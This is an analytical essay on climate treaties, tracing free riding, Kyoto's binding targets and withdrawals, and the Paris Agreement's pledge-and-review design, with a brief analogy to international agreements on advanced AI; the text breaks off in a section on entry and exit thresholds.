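# Whether the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review design survives the withdrawal of a major power, and what that implies for AI agreements

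## Climate treaties, free riding and what counts as survival

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty under which every member country writes its own plan for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, files it with the United Nations and renews it every five years. The parties then examine one another's targets and progress. This design is called pledge and review. Governments adopted it in 2015 to replace the approach of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set negotiated, legally binding emission limits for richer countries. The United States, the largest emitter after China, left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its departures test whether a treaty built on self-chosen targets can survive the loss of a major power.

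### Why emission cuts invite free riding

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, while the rest goes to countries that may have done nothing. Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without sharing the cost.

In a hypothetical group of ten countries of equal size, cutting emissions costs a country $3 billion and brings a benefit of $1 billion to each of the ten, including itself.

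| How many cut | Payoff to a country that cuts | Payoff to a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 | – |
| Nine | 6 | 9 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
| None | – | 0 |

A country is better off by 2 if it does not cut, whatever the other nine do, because it saves 3 and gives up 1. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of 7. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* presents it with China and the United States as the players, and ranks the outcomes from best to worst because the result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

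Shortly before the Paris conference, the Yale economist William Nordhaus applied this reasoning to the negotiations. In Marketplace's *Could ‘free riders’ derail climate talks?* (2015), he said that governments are tempted to promise action and then deliver hardly any of it. In his paper *Climate Clubs* (2015), he blamed free riding for the failure of Kyoto and found that, without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those whose members hardly cut emissions.

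A country can free ride inside a treaty as well as outside it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) treats joining and complying as separate problems, since no world government can force either. A country decides whether to join at the outset, but it decides every day whether to keep its promises, and if it breaks them, it can expect the others to keep theirs until they notice. Compliance can therefore be harder to secure than membership, and full membership is weak evidence that anyone is making an effort.

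In the example, one country's departure leaves each of the others worse off by 1, but cutting emissions still loses them 2, as it did before. The arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason for an exit to spread. It spreads if governments reciprocate, raising or lowering their effort with the effort they see or expect from others. The others could also respond by doing more. In Harstad's model, where gases accumulate over time, a country that emits more today induces the others to emit less later, because they face a more damaged climate. Each country can foresee this, which gives it a further reason to emit.

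Some political scientists doubt that free riding is the main obstacle. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) drew on quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and found the evidence for the free-riding account weak relative to its influence. They propose instead that the main obstacle is distributive conflict, the struggle between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy. According to Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, this criticism rests on two predictions that the free-riding account supposedly makes: governments should match one another's policies, and they should do nothing without a treaty that restrains free riders.

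Neither prediction follows strictly from the payoffs above. Refusing to cut is a country's best choice whatever others do, so it has no reason to match their cuts, and any cut that costs it less than 1 is worth making alone. A lack of evidence for matching therefore does not refute free riding, but it does bear on the effects of withdrawal. If domestic politics settles climate policy, an American exit should leave other countries roughly where their own voters and industries had put them, whereas strong reciprocity should lead them to cut less.

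### Three treaties

The Paris Agreement's parent treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments signed at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit and which now has 198 parties. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, it contained no binding targets or timetables for cutting emissions but required its members to keep meeting. They have done so almost every year since 1995 at the Conference of the Parties (COP). The parties have never agreed on a procedure for majority voting, so the COP decides by consensus, and a single determined government can block a decision.

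The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound 37 developed countries and former communist economies, together with the European Union, to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels. It required no such cuts from developing countries, including China and India. The United States abandoned the protocol in 2001, four years before it took effect. It is still formally in force, but its last round of targets ended in 2020.

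The Paris Agreement dropped Kyoto's division between countries with targets and countries without. Every party submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan and target it writes for itself. Together, the parties aim to hold global warming well below 2 °C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, and had 194 parties in January 2026.

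### What "binding" can mean

People disagreed about whether the Paris Agreement was binding as soon as governments adopted it, largely because they meant different things by the word. In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, Bodansky (2016) quotes a former president of the American Society of International Law who called the agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions" because it lacked enforceable rules and sanctions. Bodansky, an international lawyer, replies that this conflates separate issues. This section needs only three of the seven he lists: the legal form of the instrument, the kind of duty it creates, and the penalty for breach.

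A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, and the Paris Agreement either meets that definition or does not. It does. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, confirmed in a July 2025 advisory opinion that the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are legally binding. A binding treaty can still contain many provisions that are not binding. Usually, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation.

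Legal duties can be of two kinds. An obligation of result requires a party to achieve a stated outcome, such as a given cut in emissions. Kyoto's targets were of this kind. An obligation of conduct requires a party to do certain things whatever the outcome, as a doctor must treat a patient competently but need not cure them.

Whether an agreement carries penalties is also separate from whether it is legally binding. Many international agreements are fully binding but provide for no court or sanctions. Bodansky points out that American law allows trade sanctions against states that undermine an international conservation programme, even if those states have broken no rule.

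The central provision of the Paris Agreement, Article 4.2, has two sentences, which the International Court of Justice classified differently. The first requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs. This is an obligation of result, so a party that files no plan is in breach, however hard it tried. The second requires parties to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving what their NDCs set out. This is an obligation of conduct, which calls for best efforts but does not make the targets binding, so a party that tries seriously but misses its target is not in breach.

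The opinion did narrow the freedom this leaves. In 2016 Bodansky read the second sentence as creating no individual duty to implement an NDC. The Court held that the sentence binds each party individually and that the standard of effort is "stringent". It also held that each NDC must be more demanding than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition.

Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds part of this reasoning shaky because the treaty says that plans "will" show progress, and the Court read "will" almost as "shall". Rajamani was counsel for Vanuatu in the case and had no motive to belittle the outcome, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

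The advisory opinion changed little on penalties, and Rajamani's account is the most informative on this point. The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee but requires it to be "non-punitive". The committee can take up a missing NDC, and by April 2025 it had opened such proceedings concerning 171 parties, but it cannot review what an NDC contains. Expert reviewers may check a party's reports for clarity and consistency, but they may not judge whether its target is adequate. The global stocktake, held every five years, assesses only the parties' collective progress. Pressure with legal force has come from outside these procedures. In January 2026 the Hague District Court, citing the advisory opinion, ruled that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make a fair contribution to the 1.5 °C limit.

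It is unclear whether binding targets would have been better. Governments take legal duties more seriously than political promises and judge each other more harshly for breaching them. But this can also deter countries from joining or lead them to promise less. Bodansky concluded that empirical studies had not settled which effect is larger.

### Five tests of survival

A treaty with no penalties and self-chosen targets can remain in legal force long after it has stopped having any effect. The claim that such a treaty survived a withdrawal is therefore ambiguous, and five tests help make it precise.

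1. Members stay. The number of parties matters, and so does their share of world emissions, since the loss of one large emitter can outweigh the loyalty of dozens of small ones.
2. Members keep submitting plans. With 171 parties before the committee, punctuality would be too strict a standard. The test is whether a new plan arrives in each five-year round, even if late.
3. Plans grow stronger. The Paris rule that each new NDC should go further than the party's previous one is known as the progression principle. No official body rules on whether an individual party has obeyed it, so the verdict rests with outside analysts.
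4. Members carry out their plans. The evidence lies in laws, spending and emissions. Emissions alone can mislead, because a recession may deliver a target that no policy was on course to meet.
5. Members can still take joint decisions. Under a consensus rule this requires that no remaining party uses its veto to stop the common work, for instance on reporting rules or finance.

Suppose that ten countries, each emitting 100 units a year, join a treaty modeled on the Paris Agreement, and each pledges to cut its emissions to 90 within five years. No country leaves, and all ten file new plans when the second round is due. Seven repeat the target of 90, and three loosen it to 95. Meanwhile, emissions have risen to 104 per country because most governments never passed the laws their first plans described. At the annual conference, two members block every proposal, and the meeting ends without a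 decision. Judged only by membership and filings, the treaty is healthy, but it fails on every other measure, and total emissions have risen from 1,000 units to 1,040.

Now suppose one of the ten members leaves at the start and its emissions rise to 110. The other nine tighten their plans to 80 each, meet them and keep making decisions together. This treaty fails the membership test, and total emissions are 830.

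Passing all five tests would not show how much the treaty itself had achieved. The nine loyal countries might have cut to 80 without it, because solar power had become cheap or because their voters wanted cleaner air. An agreement's depth is how much more its members do than they would have done without it. Depth is much harder to observe than survival, because nobody can see how the same decade would have gone without the treaty.

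An agreement on advanced AI would have to hold together many states and many frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models. Like the drafters of a climate treaty, its drafters would have to expect that a leading state or developer may refuse to join or may leave. A developer that slows down to test a model bears the cost itself, while everyone shares in the added safety. A rival that keeps going avoids that cost and may also gain a lead. Drafters would then have to choose between flexible pledges, which a reluctant power may find easier to accept, and binding rules, which require more of those who stay.

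## Kyoto's binding targets and the countries that left, 1997–2012

Kyoto's binding targets applied to emissions from 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, emitted far more than its limit, and withdrew before anyone could rule on the breach. The countries that remained bound by their targets all met them, although an economic collapse unrelated to climate policy made their combined result look far better.

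### Targets, trading and penalties

In 1995 the parties to the UNFCCC agreed to negotiate new limits for developed countries and to exempt developing countries from new commitments in that round. The major developed countries came to Kyoto with proposals they had prepared at home and announced over the previous year. Grubb points out in *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster* that nobody imposed the numbers from above. But governments then bargained over the proposals together, and the final figures were mainly a compromise between the American and European positions.

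A guide by the UNFCCC secretariat lists the results. Six parties matter most for what followed:

| Party | Target for 2008–2012, compared with 1990 | Share of developed countries' CO2 in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | 24.2% |
| Russia | 0% | 17.4% |
| Japan | −6% | 8.5% |
| Canada | −6% | 3.3% |
| Australia | +8% | 2.1% |

Each target covered a country's total emissions over five years, so that one cold winter or bad economic year would not decide the outcome. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target 6 percent below that level received 470 million permits (five times 94 million), each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. If it emitted 490 million tonnes, it needed another 20 million permits. It could buy them from a developed country with permits to spare,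 or earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad, including in developing countries. Within limits, it could also count the carbon that its forests and farmland absorbed. A country with permits left over could sell them or, up to a point, save them for the next period.

A Compliance Committee oversaw the system. Its facilitative branch advised countries in difficulty, and its enforcement branch ruled on whether a country had met its target. Once experts had reviewed the final year's emissions, a country had 100 days to buy any permits it still lacked. If it remained short, according to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, the enforcement branch declared the breach publicly, demanded a plan to correct it and suspended the country's right to sell permits. It also deducted the shortfall, plus a 30 percent penalty, from the country's allowance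 for the next period. For example, a country that was 20 million tonnes short would have 26 million tonnes deducted.

Kyoto's penalty was strict by the standards of environmental treaties, but the deduction could hurt only a country that accepted another target. Knowing what it owed, a country could hold out for a looser target or refuse one altogether. Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, also note the common criticism that the system had no further punishment for a country that ignored the first.

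### The American refusal

In July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any new climate agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting specific, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the president could not ratify the protocol without the Senate's consent. The parties had ruled out new limits for developing countries two years earlier, so the American negotiators accepted a target in Kyoto that the Senate had, in effect, already rejected.

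The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, Bush (2001) objected that the protocol exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as evidence of a consensus against it.

These were the Senate's two conditions again. The first concerned free riding and the second concerned costs at home, which Bush emphasized in the letter. He also dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, arguing that a shift from coal to gas would raise electricity prices. Coal generated more than half of the country's electricity at the time. The price argument would have applied whatever China did, so a Chinese target might not have been enough to bring the United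 States in.

### Russia's leverage

To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including developed countries that had together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. These thresholds initially prevented any single country from vetoing the treaty, as the UNFCCC guide explains, but that changed when the United States refused to ratify. The remaining developed countries accounted for 63.9 percent of the emissions, only 8.9 points above the threshold. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could now block the protocol alone. Japan, with 8.5 percent, fell just short of a veto but could block the protocol together with either Canada or Australia.

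All four countries used this position at two conferences in 2001, in Bonn in July and in Marrakech in the autumn. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) describes what they obtained. The European Union gave up its demand for a numerical limit that would have required countries to make at least half of their cuts at home. Japan secured a delay in deciding whether the penalties would be legally binding. Countries received generous credits for carbon absorbed by forests, and would keep the right to trade even if they reported poorly on those forests. Russia held up the Bonn talks for a day to demand twice the forest credits on offer, and got them in Marrakech. *Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord* (Lyman, 2001) reported that concessions to Japan and Russia closed the deal there, hours after the talks were due to end.

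In early modelling that Dessai and colleagues cite, the protocol as it stood before these talks would have cut emissions by 755 million tonnes of carbon. The American withdrawal reduced that cut by 520 million tonnes, to 235 million. By this estimate, the concessions at Bonn then removed nearly half of what remained, leaving 130 million. The withdrawal therefore also weakened what the protocol achieved among the countries that stayed, because it made the reluctant ones indispensable.

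Russia still took three more years to ratify, although its target required no cuts. The target allowed emissions at the 1990 level, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had left them 38 percent below that level in 1999. They were still 30 percent below it in 2004, so Russia could expect to have permits to sell. According to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, the prime minister promised in September 2002 that ratification would come "in the very near future", but a year later President Putin would not give a date, and his economic adviser warned that the protocol would "doom Russia to poverty".

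Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think the hostility was very likely part of a strategy to win European concessions on Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Putin came close to confirming this in May 2004, when he said that the European Union had made concessions in the trade talks and that Russia would therefore speed up ratification. The lower house of the Russian parliament approved the protocol that October by 334 votes to 73, and it took effect on 16 February 2005. Russia had won large concessions for accepting a target that required nothing of it, which suggests that the concessions reflected its veto rather than the burden of complying.

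### Who followed the United States

Australia was the first country to follow the United States in declining to join, although it had one of the most lenient targets and had helped loosen the rules in 2001. According to Pickering and colleagues, American non-participation was one of its main arguments for staying out. Australia ratified after a change of government in late 2007, even though the United States was still outside the protocol.

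The United States also built rival forums. The most prominent was the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which relied on voluntary pledges and deliberately avoided binding targets and timetables. It eventually faded away, but Pickering and colleagues argue that it damaged the legitimacy of the UN talks before negotiations on a successor to Kyoto, because the United States took part in it and not in the protocol.

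Canada was a harder loss because it had ratified in 2002. By 2008 its emissions were about 24 percent above the 1990 level, against a target of 6 percent below. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, reports his claim that this saved the country $14 billion in penalties. The compliance system had no fines, so the figure makes sense only as an estimate of what it would cost to buy permits for the excess emissions. IISD (2011), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reported that Kent also argued the treaty "will not work" because it required no cuts from the United States or China. Withdrawal required a year's notice and took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended.

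Grubb takes the episode as evidence that international law matters, since even a government hostile to the treaty chose to leave lawfully rather than openly breach it. This is a fair reading of how Canada left, but the law had little visible effect on Canada's emissions. Kent said that the withdrawal merely formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol. The Liberal governments before it had not cut emissions to the target either. The absence of the United States gave Canada a justification, and perhaps a real worry about competing with its largest trading partner, but the failure to cut emissions had domestic origins. The binding target added a reason to leave, since under an obligation of conduct Canada could have missed its target and remained a party.

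Canada was the only country to renounce the protocol formally. According to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), Canada, Japan and Russia said in 2010 that they would accept no new commitments under Kyoto. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took the easier route of staying in the treaty without a target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Maastricht University counts 37 countries with second-period targets and puts their share of world emissions at less than 15 percent.

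The penalty for missing the first target was to deduct the shortfall from a country's second allowance. Japan had no second allowance, so the enforcement branch could not have applied this penalty if Japan had missed its first target.

### How well the others complied

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, compared the final emissions data for 2008–2012 with each country's target and its trade in permits. The 36 countries that took part fully all complied. Of these, 27 kept their own emissions within their limits, and the other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, covered their excess emissions with permits and credits from abroad. Grubb adds that the nine countries' combined excess was only about 1 percent of the emissions subject to the Kyoto limits.

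As a group, the parties' emissions fell much further than they had promised. CDC Climat's *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto* (2014) put them 24 percent below the starting level. Shishlov and colleagues calculated that the parties beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But 2.2 billion of this was "hot air", their term for surplus permits that Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries held because their economies had collapsed. Without that surplus, the group would still have beaten its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year.

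The group also beat its target by more because the United States and Canada did not take part. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that their participation would have reduced the margin by 1 billion tonnes a year. They stress that neither including the two countries nor removing the hot air would, on its own, have put the group over its limit. Together, however, the two effects come to 3.2 billion tonnes, well above the 2.4 billion by which the group beat its target. By this rough arithmetic, the group would have missed its collective target if all the intended members had taken part and there had been no post-Soviet surplus, unless the targets had pushed the United States and Canada to cut more than they did.

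There is evidence that the remaining countries did act to limit emissions. Most of those that needed credits relied more on projects in developing countries than on the Russian and eastern European surplus. Grubb also compares the results with 1999 forecasts from eleven economic models that assumed no climate action. The forecasts put western Europe's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 at 12 to 55 percent above the 1990 level and Japan's at 20 to 33 percent above. The 15 older EU members ended up about 10 percent below the 1990 level, and Japan about 6 percent above. Compliance cost the European Union less than 0.1 percent of its GDP, between a tenth and a quarter of what many experts had expected.

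This is weaker evidence of depth than it appears. The financial crisis of 2008 cut emissions just as the commitment period began, and Grubb accepts that it may explain much of the overshoot. Old forecasts can also be wrong. The low cost might mean that countries found cheap ways to cut emissions, or that the targets required little beyond what would have happened anyway. The case for a real effect is stronger for Japan, which spent heavily on foreign credits it had no other reason to buy and still complied after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 shut down its nuclear power stations.

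Pickering and colleagues note that none of the remaining parties raised its target to make up for the United States. Most did not abandon their targets either. The European Union sent delegations to Moscow, Tehran, Beijing and Tokyo to rally support for the protocol, and some scholars argue that anger at Bush's decision encouraged climate policy in other countries. Other countries therefore seem to have reciprocated the US withdrawal only modestly during the first commitment period. The larger retreat came when they had to decide whether to accept new targets.

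### Kyoto on the five tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members stay | Failed | The United States never joined and Canada left |
| Members keep submitting plans | Failed | Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no second target |
| Plans grow stronger | Mixed | Those who continued promised more, but they were a smaller group |
| Members carry out their plans | Passed | All 36 remaining countries complied |
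| Members can still take joint decisions | Passed | They completed the rules without the United States, at a high price |

The number of countries that stayed in Kyoto is a poor measure of how much the departures mattered. About 190 states remained parties, but most had never had a target, and the two countries that dropped out had produced 39 percent of developed countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. Keeping both countries in would not have solved the problem for long, because the targets never covered the countries where emissions were growing fastest. China's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions doubled from 14 percent in 1997 to 28 percent in 2015.

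On the third test, the countries in the second round promised to cut emissions by 18 percent, compared with an original goal of 5 percent for all developed countries. But the two figures cover different groups of countries, and the older EU members had already made part of the 18 percent cut.

The joint decisions of 2001 depended partly on American restraint. The United States was still a party to the UNFCCC, whose conference adopted Kyoto's rules by consensus, so it could have obstructed them. Dessai and colleagues report that the chief US negotiator said before the Bonn talks that the administration would not block other countries from seeking an agreement, but would oppose anything that harmed the United States or committed it financially.

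The perfect compliance record also depends on the departures more than the table suggests. Canada was on course for a clear breach and left before the enforcement branch could rule on it. The United States had rejected its target years before the commitment period began. If countries can leave a treaty when they expect to miss their targets, compliance among those that remain will tend to be high, so Kyoto's record cannot establish how well binding targets would have restrained an unwilling member.

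## How pledge and review replaced binding targets, 2009–2016

Pledge and review grew out of the failed Copenhagen conference of December 2009, where governments met to agree on what should follow Kyoto's first round of targets and left with little more than voluntary pledges. The Paris Agreement later gave such pledges a place in a binding treaty. Negotiators worded it so that an American president could accept it without a Senate vote, which also allowed a later president to withdraw without one.

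### Copenhagen

At Copenhagen, governments had to decide whether to extend Kyoto's targets beyond 2012, add a second treaty for the countries without targets, or replace Kyoto with a single treaty for all countries. More than a hundred heads of state or government attended, but negotiators had made too little progress beforehand for a full legal agreement to be realistic, as Bodansky explained in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (2010).

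A group of about 25 leaders, ministers and other heads of delegation negotiated a political text, the Copenhagen Accord. In it, they recognised the need to limit warming to 2 °C. Each developed country would choose its own target, base year and accounting rules, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. Developed countries also promised nearly $30 billion in aid for 2010–2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020.

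The conference could not adopt the accord because Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia, Nicaragua and a few others refused to join the consensus. They objected that a small group had bypassed the formal talks and called this a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), most negotiating groups wanted to adopt the text. After a night of talks, the COP agreed only to "take note" of it.

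Even so, by 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries, with over 80 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had sent pledges to the UNFCCC secretariat or asked to be associated with the Copenhagen Accord. China, India, Brazil and South Africa sent pledges without expressly endorsing the text. Kyoto's targets had covered about a quarter of world emissions when the protocol took effect.

Bodansky argues that far fewer countries would have made pledges if the accord had made them legally binding. Nobody can test this directly, but it fits the refusal of Canada, Japan and Russia, within a year, to take on new binding targets under Kyoto. In 2010, at Cancún, the COP wrote the Copenhagen system into formal but non-binding decisions. Until 2020 the two approaches ran side by side, with binding targets for the countries that accepted a second Kyoto round and voluntary pledges for most of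 the others.

### Pledges before the treaty

At Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new deal that would apply to every country. The European Union wanted a treaty, while India wanted to leave room for a mere COP decision. They settled on a mandate that allowed for "an agreed outcome with legal force", a phrase with no accepted meaning. By early 2015, legal experts from the delegations had largely agreed that only a treaty would satisfy the mandate.

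The parties also disputed the legal status of the targets. At Warsaw in 2013, they chose to call the targets "contributions" instead of "commitments", a word that to many implied the targets were binding. Werksman, a lead negotiator for the European Union in Paris, writes in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020) that they chose "contributions" because it was "devoid of meaning". Werksman thinks this choice made binding targets less likely and a binding treaty more likely.

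In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' climate targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and it would raise the non-fossil share of its energy to about 20 percent by then. China had not previously set a date for its emissions to stop rising, as EESI (2014), an American environmental policy institute, noted. The White House's *FACT SHEET* put the two countries' combined share of world emissions at over a third.

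The announcement weakened the old American objection that China was exempt, but it did not meet the Senate's 1997 demand that the treaty itself set specific limits for developing countries. Pickering and colleagues cite it as a sign that major economies still wanted assurances from one another, even when many had their own reasons to act. Neither government revealed what it would have pledged alone, so the episode suggests, but does not prove, that the pledges were reciprocal.

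Other countries also filed their plans before the Paris conference. By 1 October 2015, 147 parties had submitted plans. They covered 86 percent of world emissions, almost four times the share under Kyoto's first round, according to UNFCCC's *INDC Synthesis Report Press Release* (2015). By April 2016, 189 parties had filed, or 96 percent of all parties to the UNFCCC. These figures measure participation, since a country's emissions counted as covered once it had filed a plan, even if the plan allowed them to grow.

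### The gap in the first round

The first plans fell well short of the temperature goal. In October 2015 Christiana Figueres, the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, said the plans could limit warming to around 2.7 °C by 2100, compared with earlier projections of four or five degrees or more. The secretariat's report gave no temperature, because warming would depend on emissions after 2030. Independent estimates fell on both sides of 3 °C, and *Climate and development* cites a range of 2.9–3.4 °C from the UN Environment Programme. These estimates are now of historical interest, since they are based on the plans and policies of the time.

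They also depended on countries keeping their promises. About a quarter of the range of promised reductions was conditional, in many cases on foreign aid. In its May 2016 update, the secretariat calculated that even if countries met every pledge, including the conditional ones, world emissions would reach about 56 billion tonnes in 2030. IISD reported that this was an improvement on earlier projections but far from a path to 2 °C, let alone 1.5 °C.

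Part of the explanation is that each country judged its own fair share. *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, 2018) divides the emissions of a world that stays well below 2 °C among countries, using five different rules of fairness. The first NDCs added up to roughly the total that would result if every country chose the rule that allowed it the most emissions.

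Suppose two countries must keep their joint emissions to 100 units. Dividing these by population gives the first country 70 and the second 30, while dividing them by current emissions gives the first 40 and the second 60. If each country follows the rule that gives it more, together they emit 130, and both can say they have done their fair share. Self-chosen targets can therefore miss a common goal even if every country sets its target sincerely and meets it.

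### One country through the cycle

To address this gap, the Paris Agreement requires countries to make new pledges every five years. The treaty text, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, sets fixed procedures but gives countries wide discretion over substance. The table follows Arland, an invented developed country that emits 100 million tonnes a year, through one cycle.

| Stage | What the treaty requires | What Arland decides |
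|---|---|---|
| Year 1: first plan | Submit an NDC (Article 4.2) with enough information for others to understand it (4.8) | The size and form of its target: it pledges 80 million tonnes by year 11 |
| From year 1: policy | Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the NDC's objectives (4.2) | Which measures to use: it introduces a carbon tax |
| Every two years: report | Report its emissions and progress, undergo expert review and take part in a discussion with other parties (13.7, 13.11) | Whether to follow the reviewers' suggestions |
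| Year 4: global stocktake | Assess collective progress with the other parties (14) | How to use the result in its next plan |
| Year 6: new plan | Submit another NDC (4.9) that goes further than the last (4.3) | How much further: it pledges 75 million tonnes by year 16 |

The secretariat records Arland's target in a public registry (Article 4.12) rather than in the treaty itself, so Arland can revise it without asking the other parties for an amendment. Article 4.11 allows a country to adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but does not mention weakening it.

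The treaty recommends that developed countries adopt targets for absolute emissions cuts across their whole economy (Article 4.4), but Arland could legally submit a narrower target. Developing countries have even more latitude, because the treaty only encourages them to move towards such targets over time.

The COP decision that adopted the Paris Agreement requires countries to submit each new NDC nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. Bodansky considers this deadline legally binding because Article 4.9 refers to the decision. The same decision asks for progress reports at least every two years, with an exception for the least developed countries and small island states. He thinks the two-year interval is probably not binding in itself, although the duty to report regularly is.

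By year 5, Arland reports emissions of 96 million tonnes and projects 90 million for year 11. The expert reviewers can point out that Arland is behind and identify areas for improvement, and other governments can ask about the shortfall when they consider its progress. But Article 13.3 requires the whole process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. The global stocktake, which the parties first held in 2023, does not judge Arland's individual performance.

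If Arland then emits 90 million tonnes in year 11, its legal position depends on how seriously it tried to meet its target. Its government would have a good defence if it had kept the carbon tax and added other measures, but a poor one if it had repealed the tax without replacing it. The compliance committee (Article 15) could not impose a penalty in either case. Arland would also not have to carry its excess of 10 million tonnes into the next round, which Kyoto would have required.

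Suppose instead that Arland cuts its emissions by a fifth, meeting its first target, but submits no plan in year 6. It is then clearly in breach, because the treaty is stricter about submitting plans than about cutting emissions. Werksman defends this arrangement, arguing that regular reporting and review create "functional bindingness" without binding targets. The European Union hoped the compromise, which he helped negotiate, would have this effect. Whether it does depends on whether scrutiny changes what governments do.

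### Wording a president could accept alone

C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, set out three ways the United States could join the Paris Agreement: approval by two-thirds of the Senate, a law passed by both houses of Congress, or acceptance by the president without either. Republicans controlled the Senate, so the Obama administration needed an agreement that the president could join alone.

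Werksman describes three conditions that the negotiators came to understand such an agreement must meet:

- It had to fall within the president's constitutional powers over foreign policy.
- Its obligations could not go beyond those needed to carry out the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992.
- The government had to be able to carry it out under powers that Congress had already granted.

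Nobody knew exactly where these limits lay, and the administration wanted to stay well within them. A binding emission target was too risky because the president might have needed new legislation to meet it.

The European Union accepted that countries would not have to achieve their NDCs, but wanted a duty to "implement" them. Although this would have been an obligation of conduct, the United States thought it too close to a duty to achieve the target. The compromise in Article 4.2 requires countries to pursue measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. The UNFCCC already required them to pursue measures, so the new element was the link to a target.

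Finance posed a similar problem. Article 9.1 requires developed countries to provide money to developing countries but describes this as a continuation of their existing obligations under the UNFCCC. Bodansky concludes that the only new financial obligations on developed countries concern reporting.

On the last day, one verb in the final draft nearly upset the plan. The draft said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts, where an earlier version had said "should". The United States objected, partly because "shall" would have created a legal duty for developed countries that developing countries did not share. The French presidency of the conference called the change a clerical error and took responsibility for it, the secretariat restored "should", and the parties adopted the agreement.

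American politics explains much of this wording but only part of the wider design. China and India had also rejected Kyoto-style targets, and India's government was reluctant to accept limits that might slow development while hundreds of millions of Indians lacked electricity. Without the United States, the European Union might have secured the word "implement", but it would probably still have failed to get binding targets for all the major emitters. Bodansky's *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (2016) describes the result as an agreement that "reflects rather than drives national policy", with reporting and review to push countries further.

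Because the United States joined by executive action, its membership depended on one person, the president. Werksman recalls that the European Union saw Article 4.2 as a way to bind future American administrations to pursue their targets as seriously as Obama's had pursued its Copenhagen pledge. But the obligation applies only while a country remains a member. He also notes that international agreements survive changes of government better when more than one branch of government has approved them. Pickering and colleagues write that Obama's use of executive action made it easier for a later president to leave, and for another to return.

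Senate approval of the Paris Agreement would not have prevented a president from withdrawing unilaterally. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without a Senate vote. Approval might have made leaving politically harder by giving senators a stake in the agreement. But the agreement lacked the votes in 2016, so the United States realistically had to choose between a fragile membership and not joining.

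### Entry and exit

Under Article 21, the agreement took effect thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of world emissions, had joined. Kyoto's emissions threshold had counted only developed countries, so when the United States refused to join, Russia gained a veto. The Paris threshold counted every country's emissions, and no single country emitted enough to block the agreement. Even if neither China nor the United States had joined, the other countries could have reached 55 percent, though only if nearly all of them joined.

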